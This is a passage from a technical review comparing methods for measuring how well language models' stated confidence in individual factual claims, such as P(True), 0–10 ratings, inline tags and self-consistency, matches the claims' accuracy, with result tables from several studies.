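*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* comes closer to changing one thing at a time. It compares P(True) on the bare claim, P(True) with the topic attached, and a 0-to-10 rating with the topic attached. Comparing the two versions of P(True) shows the effect of adding the topic, although the printed prompt tells the model not to judge the claim by the topic. Comparing the rating with P(True) when both include the topic mostly shows the effect of the response format.

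The claims came from three sets of long answers: biographies of 500 people, answers to LongFact's 1,140 questions on 38 topics, and descriptions of 7,917 entities that users had mentioned in conversations with chatbots (WildHallu). GPT-4o split the answers into claims and checked them against Wikipedia and Google results. The figures below are averages over three small models from 2023 and 2024 (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B).

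| Method | Biographies: ECE / AUROC | LongFact: ECE / AUROC | WildHallu: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True), bare claim | 0.31 / 0.75 | 0.17 / 0.70 | 0.21 / 0.78 |
| P(True), with topic | 0.29 / 0.76 | 0.14 / 0.76 | 0.17 / 0.82 |
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 0.38 / 0.67 | 0.06 / 0.66 | 0.11 / 0.73 |
| Self-consistency with 20 answers | 0.12 / 0.83 | 0.08 / 0.80 | 0.11 / 0.82 |

Adding the topic to P(True) raised the AUROC in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset, left it unchanged in the other two, and lowered the ECE in eight of the nine.

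The rating from 0 to 10 had the lowest ECE of the three prompts in seven of the nine combinations, but also the lowest AUROC in seven. On LongFact, Qwen2-7B's ratings had an ECE of 0.035, but their AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.78 for P(True) with the topic. A reader could use these ratings to estimate how many claims were true, but P(True) would be better for choosing which ones to check. On LongFact and WildHallu, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B had a lower ECE with the rating than with self-consistency.

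The good calibration didn't extend to biographies, where the ECE of the ratings was above 0.4 for Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. Only 40 to 50% of the biography claims were true, so using the overall share of true claims as the confidence for every claim would give a Brier score of about 0.24 or 0.25. All three prompts did worse with all three models, scoring from 0.26 to 0.43. Self-consistency scored between 0.17 and 0.19.

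Larger models gave much better calibrated ratings on biographies. The ECE of the 0–10 rating fell from 0.27 to 0.11 between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B, and from 0.42 to 0.11 between Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-72B. The AUROC also rose, though only from 0.71 to 0.73 for Llama. The calibration of self-consistency hardly changed with model size, and its AUROC often fell slightly. As a result, the ratings of the two largest models had a slightly higher AUROC than self-consistency on LongFact and WildHallu, but were still about ten points lower on biographies.

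Some of that catching up may come from how the study computed self-consistency. It used Llama-3-8B to decide whether a fresh answer supported a claim, whichever model had written the answer. Each model also rated claims from its own answers, so models of different sizes weren't compared on the same claims. A larger model might write claims that are easier to rate.

The study also divided each answer into five equal parts and averaged the confidence scores within each part. With all three prompts, confidence fell from the beginning of the answer to the end. Since the prompts don't show the model where a claim appeared in the answer, the fall must come from the claims themselves. Min and colleagues had found that later facts were less accurate, so confidence at least moved in the same direction as accuracy. By contrast, self-consistency was lowest in the middle. The paper's proposed explanation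 is that answers tend to open and close with general statements, which recur in most fresh answers, and put specific details in between.

### What self-consistency picks up

Self-consistency beat the stated confidences in most of these comparisons, so it helps to know what it measures. A fresh answer can fail to support a claim either by contradicting it or by leaving it out. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* includes a variant that ignores omissions and computes

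$$\frac{\text{supporting answers}}{\text{supporting answers} + \text{contradicting answers}}.$$

This variant, which ignores omissions, had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66 with the three small models, while ordinary self-consistency reached 0.77 to 0.84. Much of self-consistency's ability to separate correct claims from incorrect ones therefore comes from counting omissions. If three of ten new biographies mention Mary Anning's fellowship and the other seven leave it out, the variant gives the claim 1.0 instead of 0.3.

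Self-consistency will rate a true but minor detail low because most fresh answers will omit it. If the subject's Wikipedia article omits it too, some fact-checkers will label it false, and the low rating will wrongly count as a detected error. This could inflate self-consistency's lead over stated confidence, although none of these studies measures by how much.

Stated confidence adds information that self-consistency lacks. With Llama-3-8B, the harmonic mean of self-consistency and the 0–10 rating had an AUROC of 0.84 on biographies, 0.80 on LongFact and 0.87 on WildHallu, compared with 0.83, 0.77 and 0.82 for self-consistency alone. The harmonic mean has no weights to tune, so the two scores can be combined without labelled claims.

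Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they averaged self-consistency with the later ratings. Self-consistency produces many ties, especially with few samples, and the ratings can break them. The AUROC on biographies rose from 0.84 to 0.87 with five answers from GPT-3.5, but didn't rise with ten answers from GPT-4. On Natural Questions, where GPT-4's ratings were worse than guessing, adding them lowered the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.61. Combining the two is safe only after checking that the ratings are better than guessing.

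### Results with newer models

Bouchard and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with five models, the newest from 2025. They asked for a stated confidence in each claim, following Tian and colleagues, and compared it with agreement among ten fresh answers. To measure agreement, they used a small language-inference model to estimate the probability that each fresh answer implied the claim, then averaged these probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no votes. The results for biographies were as follows.

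| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, self-consistency | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

Self-consistency ranked claims better than stated confidence did for every model, by 10 to 17 points. GPT-4o's stated confidence was better calibrated than its self-consistency, but had an AUROC of only 0.61. The larger model in each family ranked claims worse (Gemini 2.5 Pro below Flash, and GPT-4o below GPT-4o mini), so the advantage of size in the older open models doesn't seem to hold generally.

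A useful benchmark is again to give every claim the same rating, equal to the share of the model's claims that were true. That share ranged from 65% to 79% across models, which gives Brier scores between 0.16 and 0.23. The stated confidences did worse than this constant for all five models, though only barely for Llama 4. Self-consistency did better than the constant for every model except GPT-4o. However, the constant requires knowing the share of true claims in advance.

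The gap was smaller on 400 questions about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, mostly because self-consistency did worse on them. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.65, and self-consistency had 0.67 to 0.72.

The same models also rated whole sentences from their biographies. Their ECE was 0.28 to 0.48 for sentences, much higher than the 0.09 to 0.23 for claims, which is expected given how strictly sentences were graded.

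Self-consistency keeps its lead with only a few samples. Bouchard and colleagues found that going from one fresh answer to three raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.07, while going beyond five usually added less than 0.01.

A paper from August 2026 by Abbasli and colleagues says less about prompts, because it uses mostly short factual questions and no model newer than DeepSeek-R1. Its confidence for a claim is a weighted mixture,

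$$\alpha \times \text{consistency} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{self-rating},$$

with the weight $\alpha$ chosen on held-out data where possible. For the closed models and DeepSeek-R1, the self-rating is a verbal label. For the smaller open models it is the average token probability of the claim, so the results don't compare the same kind of rating across models.

The best result, an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on TriviaQA, has a weight of 1, so it reflects only self-consistency and not the model's self-rating. The same setting had an ECE of 0.022 on the held-out data, which suggests that the third decimal means little. The AUROC was 0.62, so the ranking was not as good as the excellent calibration.

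In the paper, self-ratings worked poorly on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common misconceptions. With a weight of 0, which leaves only the self-rating, GPT-4o had an ECE of 0.41 and an AUROC of 0.37, so false claims tended to get higher ratings than true ones. Consistency does not always fix this, because a model may repeat a misconception in every sample. With a weight of 1, the three small open models had ECEs between 0.38 and 0.51 on the same questions.

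### Rating a claim against its alternatives

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, propose that some of this overconfidence comes from what they call suggestibility. When a model has little information about a subject, the mere presence of a claim in the prompt may make the model more likely to accept it. In their example, a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan gives 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and also 60% that he was born in 1990. At most one of these can be true, so the two confidences should not add up to more than 100%.

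In a test of this idea, models rated a claim and several incompatible alternatives in separate calls, and the confidences were added up. The total was higher on average when the original claim was false, both for short answers and for claims in biographies. This fits the explanation, but the alternatives to a false claim may also be more plausible than those to a true one, since one of them could be correct.

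Their correction divides the claim's confidence by the total. If $f(c_0)$ is the stated confidence in the original claim and $f(c)$ the confidence in an alternative $c$, the corrected confidence is

$$\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w(c)\, f(c)\Bigr)}.$$

The weight $w(c)$ is small for an alternative that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original claim. A separate language-inference model supplies the weights. Taking the maximum with 1 ensures that the correction never raises a confidence. In the Kang Ji-hwan example, it turns each 60% into 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%.

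The full method, DINCO, averages this corrected confidence with self-consistency. It generates five alternatives and five fresh answers, while plain self-consistency uses ten fresh answers. Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested it on claims from biographies of 183 people, with GPT-4.1 as the fact-checker.

| Method | Qwen3-8B: ECE / AUROC | Gemma-3-4B: ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.53 / 0.68 |
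| Percentage rating | 0.33 / 0.75 | 0.48 / 0.65 |
| Percentage rating, corrected | 0.18 / 0.69 | 0.09 / 0.74 |
| Self-consistency | 0.16 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.79 |
| DINCO with percentage ratings | 0.05 / 0.78 | 0.12 / 0.81 |

The correction greatly reduced the ECE for both models, but the AUROC, which measures ranking, rose for Gemma and fell for Qwen. DINCO's improvement over self-consistency was also mainly in calibration, with an AUROC only one or two points higher. A user who only wants to know which claims to check first would gain little from the extra steps.

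Percentage ratings ranked claims better than P(True) for Qwen but worse for Gemma, so neither prompt is better in general. The prompts also differ in more than format, because only the percentage prompt tells the model that the claim "was found in a passage" about the person. In *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations*, P(True) usually ranked claims better than the numerical rating, but that paper used different models, prompts and scales.

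An example in the appendix shows that stray formatting can sharply change a P(True) value. Qwen3-8B gave a probability of 0.07 to the statement that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Chandni in the film *Chandni Chowk to China*. When the same sentence had stray asterisks around it, the probability was 1.00. Wang and Stengel-Eskin don't discuss this case, and one example doesn't show how often this happens. But a claim splitter can easily leave such marks in its output, so it is sensible to strip them before rating.

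### Using the ratings as a filter

Claim ratings can also guide edits to the answer. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) use them to filter claims. According to Jiang and colleagues, who adapted their own split-and-score prompt from that paper, the method splits an answer into claims, scores each with a form of self-consistency and removes those below a threshold. In Jiang and colleagues' version, a model then writes the remaining claims up as a new paragraph.

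The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set it so that the filtered answers reach a chosen level of factuality. The guarantee covers new questions of the same kind as the examples. It holds even when the scores are poor, but the filter then deletes more true claims. If true and false claims have the same ratings, the filter can only make answers more factual by deleting nearly everything.

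A filter uses only the order of the ratings, so it depends on discrimination. That is why Jiang and colleagues report no calibration measures.

Ties also limit how finely a filter can be adjusted. A rating with six phrases allows at most five cut-offs between "keep everything" and "delete everything", and fewer if the model uses only some of the phrases. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested Qwen3-8B on short TriviaQA answers, P(True) was so often at its maximum that even the strictest threshold that accepted any answers let through 24% of the false ones.

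Filtering works well with better scores. In a test on 180 biographies with GPT-3.5, Jiang and colleagues pooled claims from several answers before filtering. The filtered answers were up to 18% more factual than ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Breaking ties in self-consistency with later ratings worked better than breaking them with scores from the splitting step, especially when the filter kept more claims. Their best scores came from a graph that links each claim to the answers supporting it, in which they rated each claim by how closely it was connected to the rest of the graph.

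Bouchard and colleagues removed the lower-scoring half of the claims from biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. They warn that a filtered answer seems more confident because filtering deletes doubtful claims instead of flagging them, even though some errors remain. Their software therefore keeps the original answer and all the scores.

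### How far a fixed set of claims can take the comparison

Comparing prompts on the same claims supports firm conclusions only when the prompts differ in a single respect. Separating the effects of timing and scale in the study by Jiang and colleagues would require four prompts, one for each combination of the two scales and the two timings (during the split into claims or afterwards). All four would also have to show the model the same passage and cover the same number of claims per call. Even if timing alone changed the ratings, the comparison would not explain why.

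Small differences also need better statistics than some of these papers use. Jiang and colleagues report significant p-values for their own method against every baseline on the two main datasets, but they computed them by applying a significance test to bootstrap resamples. Taking more resamples makes such a p-value smaller without adding data. The gap between 0.54 and 0.75 on biographies is large enough to be convincing anyway, but a gap of one or two points isn't, especially when many claims come from the same answer.

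The more basic limit is that the answer was finished before anyone asked about confidence. Asking for confidence during writing might change what the model writes. The model might leave out Anning's fellowship, for example, instead of including it with a low score. The biography would then be more accurate, but a test on a fixed list of claims would not measure the improvement. Computing an AUROC for the new biography would even be impossible, because it would contain no false claim to rank. Testing inline tags therefore requires letting the answer vary and measuring its accuracy and length along with the ratings.

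## Confidence tags written along with the answer

With inline tags, a model rates each sentence right after writing it, before writing the rest of the answer. Because the model generates text one token at a time, based on all the text so far, each score depends on the question, the sentence being rated, and all earlier sentences and scores.

For a question $q$ and an answer with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ and scores $c_1, \dots, c_n$, the probability of the whole tagged answer is

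$$P(s_1,c_1,\dots,s_n,c_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid q, s_{<i}, c_{<i})\; P(c_i \mid q, s_{\le i}, c_{<i}),$$

where $s_{<i}$ means all sentences before sentence $i$, and $s_{\le i}$ also includes sentence $i$. The second factor produces the score. The first produces the next sentence, and it contains the earlier scores, so a tag can influence the text that follows. After giving a sentence a 2, for example, a model might move on to safer facts. Earlier scores also feed into later ones, and a model that has written four 9s in a row may write a fifth partly out of habit.

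A model that writes each confidence tag along with its claim can't go back and change a score. Zhang and colleagues print an answer from one of their trained models about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 US Supreme Court decision on expert testimony. The third sentence wrongly states that a court-appointed panel of scientific advisors took over the job of evaluating expert evidence, and it is tagged 8 out of 10. Three sentences later, the answer correctly assigns that job to the trial judge, with a tag of 10, but the model could no longer lower the 8. If it had rated the claims after writing the whole paragraph, it might have caught the conflict.

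A tag also omits some of what the model computed. After opening the tag, the model assigns a probability to each possible score and usually prints the most probable one. If 10 had a probability of 0.4, and 9 and 5 had 0.3 each, the tag would be 10 even though the average is 8.2. Zhang and colleagues looked at these probabilities for a true sentence about King's College, Cambridge. A model that had learned to tag only by imitating examples ranked 10 first but 0 second, ahead of 1 and 4. It printed a sensible score, but it seems to have treated the numbers more as separate labels than as points on a scale. This result comes from a single sentence, so it only illustrates the problem.

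### Free-form and iterative tagging

In free-form tagging, the model produces both factors of the formula, the text and the scores. In iterative tagging, the sentences come from an earlier run of the original model without tags, and the tagging model supplies only

$$c_i = \underset{c \in \{0,\dots,10\}}{\arg\max}\; P\bigl(c \mid q, (s_1,c_1), \dots, (s_{i-1},c_{i-1}), s_i\bigr).$$

Free-form results are hard to compare across models because each model rates different sentences. Suppose two models tag every sentence with a 9. The first sticks to well-known facts and gets 90% of its sentences right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. The second goes into more detail and gets half of its sentences right, so it looks overconfident by 40 points, even though both models tag in the same way. Ranking measures have a similar problem because they depend on how much the sentences differ in accuracy.

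Iterative tagging avoids this problem, but it tests only the scoring.

A little evidence suggests that tagging doesn't have to make answers shorter or less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared answers from the original Llama-3-8B with free-form answers from versions they trained to tag, using the WildHallu questions. The original averaged 134 words per answer and a truth score of 0.72. The trained versions averaged between 131 and 134 words and scored 0.73 or 0.74. An untrained model might react differently to a request for tags.

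### How well untrained models scored their sentences

The table shows results for two small open models from 2024 before any training. Each cell gives the calibration error (ECE-M) and then the Spearman correlation between confidence and truth score, sentence by sentence.

| Model and method | WildHallu | Biographies | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct prompting | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.24 / 0.01 | 0.24 / 0.05 |
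| Llama-3-8B, separate 0–10 rating | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 0.22 / 0.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, P(True) | 0.24 / 0.16 | 0.29 / 0.17 | 0.24 / 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B, self-consistency | 0.24 / 0.48 | 0.27 / 0.59 | 0.22 / 0.57 |
| Gemma-2-9B, direct prompting | 0.26 / 0.29 | 0.29 / 0.36 | 0.28 / 0.24 |
| Gemma-2-9B, separate 0–10 rating | 0.19 / 0.35 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.36 |
| Gemma-2-9B, P(True) | 0.23 / 0.25 | 0.25 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.26 |
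| Gemma-2-9B, self-consistency | 0.18 / 0.43 | 0.17 / 0.53 | 0.17 / 0.49 |

Direct prompting gave Llama-3-8B a calibration error of only 6.0% on WildHallu (the first cell), while the other five calibration errors for direct prompting lie between 24% and 29%. But the correlation was only 0.09, so the scores contained almost no information about which sentences were wrong. The most likely explanation is that Llama gave similar scores to nearly everything, and on WildHallu these happened to be close to the average truth score. Rater A, who gave every claim 0.8, got a perfect ECE in the same way. On the other two datasets, Llama's scores were no longer close to the average. The 6% is therefore not evidence that untrained tags are well calibrated.

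Separate ratings correlated better with the truth than direct prompting did in all six comparisons, by 4 to 13 points. Llama's separate ratings still correlated very weakly with the truth, 34 to 48 points below self-consistency. Gemma's were within 14 points of self-consistency.

The scores from direct prompting were somewhat more informative about whole answers. When Zhang and colleagues averaged Llama's scores over each answer and compared answers with each other, the correlation rose from 0.09 to 0.30 on WildHallu and from 0.01 to 0.19 on biographies. Part of the rise is expected, because averaging removes some noise. The rise is also consistent with scores that partly reflect how accurate the model is on a subject but don't distinguish true sentences about that subject from false ones.

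### Which design the direct-prompting row used

Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their direct prompting baseline used free-form or iterative tagging. In their list of baselines, they describe it only as prompting the original model directly. Their appendix includes prompts for the trained taggers, P(True), separate ratings and fact-checking, but none labeled with this baseline's name.

The rest of the paper suggests iterative tagging, since the row appears in the appendix tables for iterative tagging but not in those for free-form tagging. A set of calibration plots labelled as iterative tagging also includes the untrained model, which the paper describes there as severely overconfident. The prompt was presumably the one used for the trained taggers.

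If so, the comparison with separate ratings is fairly well controlled. Both prompts define the scale in the same words and differ mainly in what the model is given. When tagging, the model has the text up to the current sentence and its earlier scores, while for separate ratings it has the full paragraph but no earlier scores. Either difference could explain the advantage of separate ratings.

These experiments therefore also have no free-form result for an untrained model. They measure how well such a model scores existing text, which is a different task from scoring an answer while writing it.

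After reinforcement learning that changed fewer than 1% of its parameters, Llama-3-8B reached a correlation of 0.57 to 0.60 in iterative tagging on WildHallu entities it hadn't seen in training. The model probably already had much of the necessary knowledge but didn't use it when it was only prompted.

### Broken tags, hidden scores and cost

Free-form results for untrained models may be missing because such models often fail to produce tags in the requested format. Zhang and colleagues found this problem with both models and had to train them on the format first.

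Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) had similar trouble with a small model in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, where they trained Llama-3.1-8B to put a score after each sentence. When they left out the rewards for correct formatting, few of the scores were valid. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model also frequently failed to close a tag and then produced nonsense text. These failures happened during or after training, so they don't show how often prompting fails. Larger and newer models probably break the format much less often.

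Anyone who uses confidence tags should count them before scoring them. If a script drops untagged sentences without reporting it, the results cover only the tagged sentences, which may be the easier ones.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether earlier scores matter by hiding them from their two trained models during iterative tagging on WildHallu. One model was trained with GRPO and the other with DPO.

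| Trained model | ECE-M, scores visible | ECE-M, scores hidden | Spearman, scores visible | Spearman, scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.025 | 0.044 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.60 | 0.52 |

Both models performed worse when the earlier scores were hidden. The paper suggests that an earlier score serves as an anchor, letting the model focus on the current sentence instead of judging the whole text again. There are two simpler explanations. The models were trained only with scores visible, so the format without them was unfamiliar. And according to the paper's formula, when scores were hidden the model received only the question, the previous sentence and the current one, so most of the earlier text may have been removed too.

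The table supports the paper's advice to leave earlier scores visible when using these trained models. It hardly supports the main text's claim that this test confirms earlier scores do not affect the current one, since a model that ignored earlier scores shouldn't get worse without them. An untrained model might behave differently, and the tendency to repeat the last score could be a bigger problem there.

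The strongest argument for tags is that they save time. Like free-form tagging, iterative tagging was much faster than the sampling methods, even counting the time to write the text, because the tagging step adds only a short score for each sentence.

### Confidence with the answer or in a second call

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, from September 2026, tests much newer models without training. It first compares confidence given with a short answer to confidence given afterward. DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 100 trivia questions from TriviaQA, returning an answer and a confidence together. A second call then showed the model its answer and asked for the probability that it was true. The paper calls this second number P(True), but this report calls it a post-hoc rating because the model writes it out as text. Three more calls asked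 the question again from scratch.

The results cover 99 questions, because the researchers dropped one with a disputed answer.

| Model and method | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash, second call | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash, three fresh answers | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
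| Claude Sonnet 5, second call | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, three fresh answers | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

Confidence given with the answer was better calibrated for both models. It had the higher AUROC for only one of them, but the AUROC differences (0.036 and 0.022) are too small to interpret. DeepSeek made only nine errors and Sonnet eight, so a single wrong answer accounts for 0.11 of DeepSeek's AUROC and 0.125 of Sonnet's. A different confidence rating on one wrong answer could reverse either difference.

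DeepSeek's calibration gap is more convincing because it draws on all 99 answers. In the second call, its average confidence was 0.776, while 90.9% of its answers were correct. The difference of 0.133 equals the ECE, so the second call made DeepSeek underconfident at nearly every confidence level. Its Brier score of 0.132 was also worse than the 0.083 it would have got by giving every answer a confidence of 0.909. Tian and colleagues also found that asking in two stages worsened the calibration of gpt-3.5-turbo. But these results come from one wording of the second call, and the paper found that rewording it shifts the scores.

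For both models, agreement among fresh answers was the worst way to rank answers, whereas self-consistency usually did best on claims from long answers. Agreement did poorly partly because three samples allow only four values, so many answers tie. Another reason is that all three fresh answers repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. These strong models may make few random slips on trivia, so that more of their remaining errors are persistent misconceptions, but seventeen errors are too few to establish that.

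The labels needed correcting even on these short questions. Automatic matching had marked 14 of DeepSeek's answers wrong, but four of them were right, and a fifth was the disputed one about the origin of French fries. One "error" in the study was answering "Hazell" where the reference had "James Hazell". In another case, the reference answer gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. With so few errors, each bad label has a large effect on the results.

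### One hundred tagged biography claims

The same paper then tested tags on longer content. DeepSeek Flash wrote exactly five separate claims about each of 20 people from the *FActScore* list, with a confidence for each claim, all in one response. The output is a list of tagged claims rather than tagged prose, which avoids having one score cover both a true and a false claim. The format also leaves the model free to pick safe facts, since almost anyone with a Wikipedia page has at least five.

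Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the claims without seeing the confidences, using up to the first 30,000 characters of each person's Wikipedia article. It marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 by hand and changed 15 of them to "supported" or "insufficient evidence". That left 83 supported claims, 12 with insufficient evidence, and five contradicted.

The average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. One of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.9. The AUROC was 0.884, so the false claims tended to rank low, but their scores were still high. A reader who took 0.83 at face value would expect about five in six such claims to be true.

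Five false claims are far too few for a reliable estimate. Each accounts for a fifth of the AUROC, and different scores on two of them could have turned a good result into a mediocre one. The paper calls the result descriptive. The result also covers only one model, since Sonnet was used only for labelling.

Another limitation is that the researchers hand-checked only the claims marked as contradicted, so a false claim that Sonnet had marked as supported would still count as true. If just five of the 83 supported claims were false, the number of false claims would double, and the AUROC could rise or fall substantially.

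Whether DeepSeek looks underconfident or overconfident depends on the 12 claims with insufficient evidence. Without them, its average confidence was 0.91 and 94% of its claims were true, so it was slightly underconfident. Bouchard and colleagues grade a claim as false if the article doesn't mention it, which would lower the accuracy to 83%. DeepSeek would then look overconfident unless its average confidence in those 12 claims was below about 0.2, which is hard to believe given its high confidence in the other claims.

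### Asking about correctness or about certainty

A tag prompt can ask how likely a sentence is to be correct, as the prompt from Zhang and colleagues does, or how certain the model is of it, as the main prompt from Liu and colleagues does. The Liu prompt asks for a number from 0.00 to 1.00 that matches the model's internal certainty about the sentence, and it names five ranges, from "very low certainty" (up to 0.30) to "very high certainty" (from 0.91). It also tells the model that it has perfect access to its internal confidence. This instructs the model to act as if it had that access, but the experiments don't show that it does.

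The two questions have different ideal answers when a model is confident in a false claim. If every new biography of Mary Anning that the model wrote repeated that she was a fellow of the Geological Society, a tag of 1.0 would accurately report the model's certainty, but the ideal tag for whether the claim is true would be 0. In practice, a model has little evidence besides its own certainty, so it may answer both questions in much the same way. Its answers might differ for a fact that it has learned people often get wrong.

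Liu and colleagues compared six versions of the prompt, but only after training Llama-3.1-8B with each one. Their measure is faithful calibration, so the truth of the sentences doesn't count. For an answer with $L$ sentences, it starts from

$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} |c_l - g_l|,$$

where $c_l$ is the tag on sentence $l$ and $g_l$ is the sentence's average agreement with 20 fresh answers. An answer that neither supports nor contradicts the sentence counts as half. The final score averages $F$ evenly over the range of certainty the model shows, so that a large group of easy questions can't dominate. A score of 1 is perfect, and constant or random tags get about 0.5.

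| What the prompt asked for or added | Score after training |
|---|---|
| How likely the sentence is to be correct | 0.63 |
| Certainty about the content, ignoring correctness | 0.65 |
| Certainty, with a description of the model as aware of its own confidence | 0.68 |
| The same, with named ranges on the scale | 0.72 |
| The same, with longer descriptions of the ranges | 0.66 |
| The rules by which training would reward the tags | 0.65 |

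Asking for certainty instead of correctness gained 0.02, a small difference between separately trained models. The measure also favours the certainty prompt, because it measures certainty. Adding the named ranges gained twice as much, but the longer descriptions erased that gain.

These results don't show how an untrained model would tag its claims with either prompt. The paper reports a score of 0.60 for the original Llama, but with a prompt that asks for hedges in words, so the score can't serve as a baseline for the tags. A direct test would run both prompts on untrained models and score the same sentences for truth and consistency.

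### Reasoning about each claim before writing the answer

The prompt in *Think Through Uncertainty* (April 2026) has the model state its confidence before it writes the answer. The model goes through the possible claims one by one, explains in words how sure it is of each, and gives each a number and a confidence score. It then lists all the claims as self-contained statements with their scores. Finally, it writes an answer using only claims from the list, with the scores in brackets.

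This order lets the model use its confidence to decide what to write, whereas a tag placed after a sentence can't affect that sentence. The prompt includes a worked example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886 in Chicago. In the sample reasoning, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before gets 0.4 because sources differ on the number. The vaguer claim that police killed several gets 0.95, and the final answer uses only that claim. The instructions also tell the model to list every claim it thinks of, however doubtful, so that uncertain claims are recorded even when the answer leaves them out.

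In the example, 17 of the 19 claims have a confidence of 0.95 or more. A model may copy this pattern along with the format and score most of its own claims near 1, whether or not such high confidence is justified.

*Think Through Uncertainty* used this prompt to produce training data, and its main comparison doesn't include a model that was only given the prompt. The figures for the original Llama-3.1-8B come from token probabilities, not from confidence tags written in the answer. The closest model in the comparison was trained to imitate responses in this format, but a larger model had first used fact-checking results to raise the confidence for supported claims and lower it for unsupported ones.

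Even with this help, the imitating model's scores were weak. Its AUROC was 0.563 on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to produce false answers, and 0.620 on biographies. On biographies, its ECE was 0.361 and its Brier score was 0.395, far worse than the 0.25 from giving every claim a confidence of 0.5. Training to imitate can itself hurt performance, so prompting alone could do better. But an 8B model with only the prompt probably wouldn't do much better, because it wouldn't have practised on corrected scores.

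An output printed in the appendix shows how written reasoning can go wrong. The question gives the series hydrogen, lithium, boron and asks for the next three items. The model's answer calls these the first three elements of the periodic table. The explanation given is that this is a basic fact of chemistry seen in many sources, and the claim gets a confidence of 0.99. Hydrogen, lithium and boron are actually elements 1, 3 and 5. The explanation reads like a reason for confidence but doesn't check the claim, and listing the first few elements would have exposed the mistake.

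## Verbal labels and hedges compared with numbers

Prompts can elicit confidence in words in three ways, which studies often treat as one. One kind of prompt lists phrases with a percentage beside each, such as "Less than even (40%)". Another lists only the phrases, perhaps from "very low" to "very high", without defining them. A third has no list and instructs the model to make its doubts clear in the text, which might produce "I believe the Geological Society elected Mary Anning a fellow".

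A list of phrases with percentages is in effect a numeric scale with few steps, because the model picks each phrase with its number in the prompt. The question of whether words work better than numbers therefore mostly concerns the other two forms, labels without percentages and free hedges.

### Turning words into numbers

When the prompt states the percentage each phrase stands for, the scorer can use those percentages directly, and the only precision lost is from rounding. With six phrases spaced evenly from 0 to 100%, rounding changes a confidence by at most 10 points.

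If a prompt doesn't define its verbal labels as percentages, they have to be assigned numbers some other way. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses the simplest method, placing the labels at equal intervals between 0 and 1. This assumes that models use the words as if they were evenly spaced, and it doesn't fully determine the values. With five labels, "very high" is 1.0 if it sits at the end of the scale, but 0.9 if it sits in the middle of the top fifth.

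Other studies take the values from people, as Tian and colleagues did with their survey. Band and colleagues use a table of ten phrases from a 1990 human study, in which "likely" means 0.75 and "possible" means 0.3, and have Claude 2 extend it to other phrases. These values vary with their source, so the same answers can get different calibration errors. "Possible" averages about 0.37 in a summary of older human studies, and recent models assign it about 0.51. If half of the claims that a model calls "possible" are true, the calibration error on those claims is 0.20 with a value of 0.3, 0.13 with 0.37 and 0.01 with 0.51.

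When a model chooses from a fixed list of phrases, the numbers assigned to the phrases affect calibration but not AUROC, as long as the phrases stay in the same order. Results from different label studies are therefore easier to compare on AUROC than on ECE.

Free hedges are harder to convert to numbers because the conversion can also put them in the wrong order. Scorers often have a language model read each sentence and estimate how confident it sounds. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested such judges against people in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* They had four models write answers to SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, at five levels of confidence. Crowdworkers rated how confident 10,000 of these sentences sounded, from 0 to 100. The table shows each method's root mean squared error, a measure of its typical distance from the average human rating.

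| Method of reading a hedge | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt from earlier studies | 17 |
| GPT-5, asked directly | 14 |
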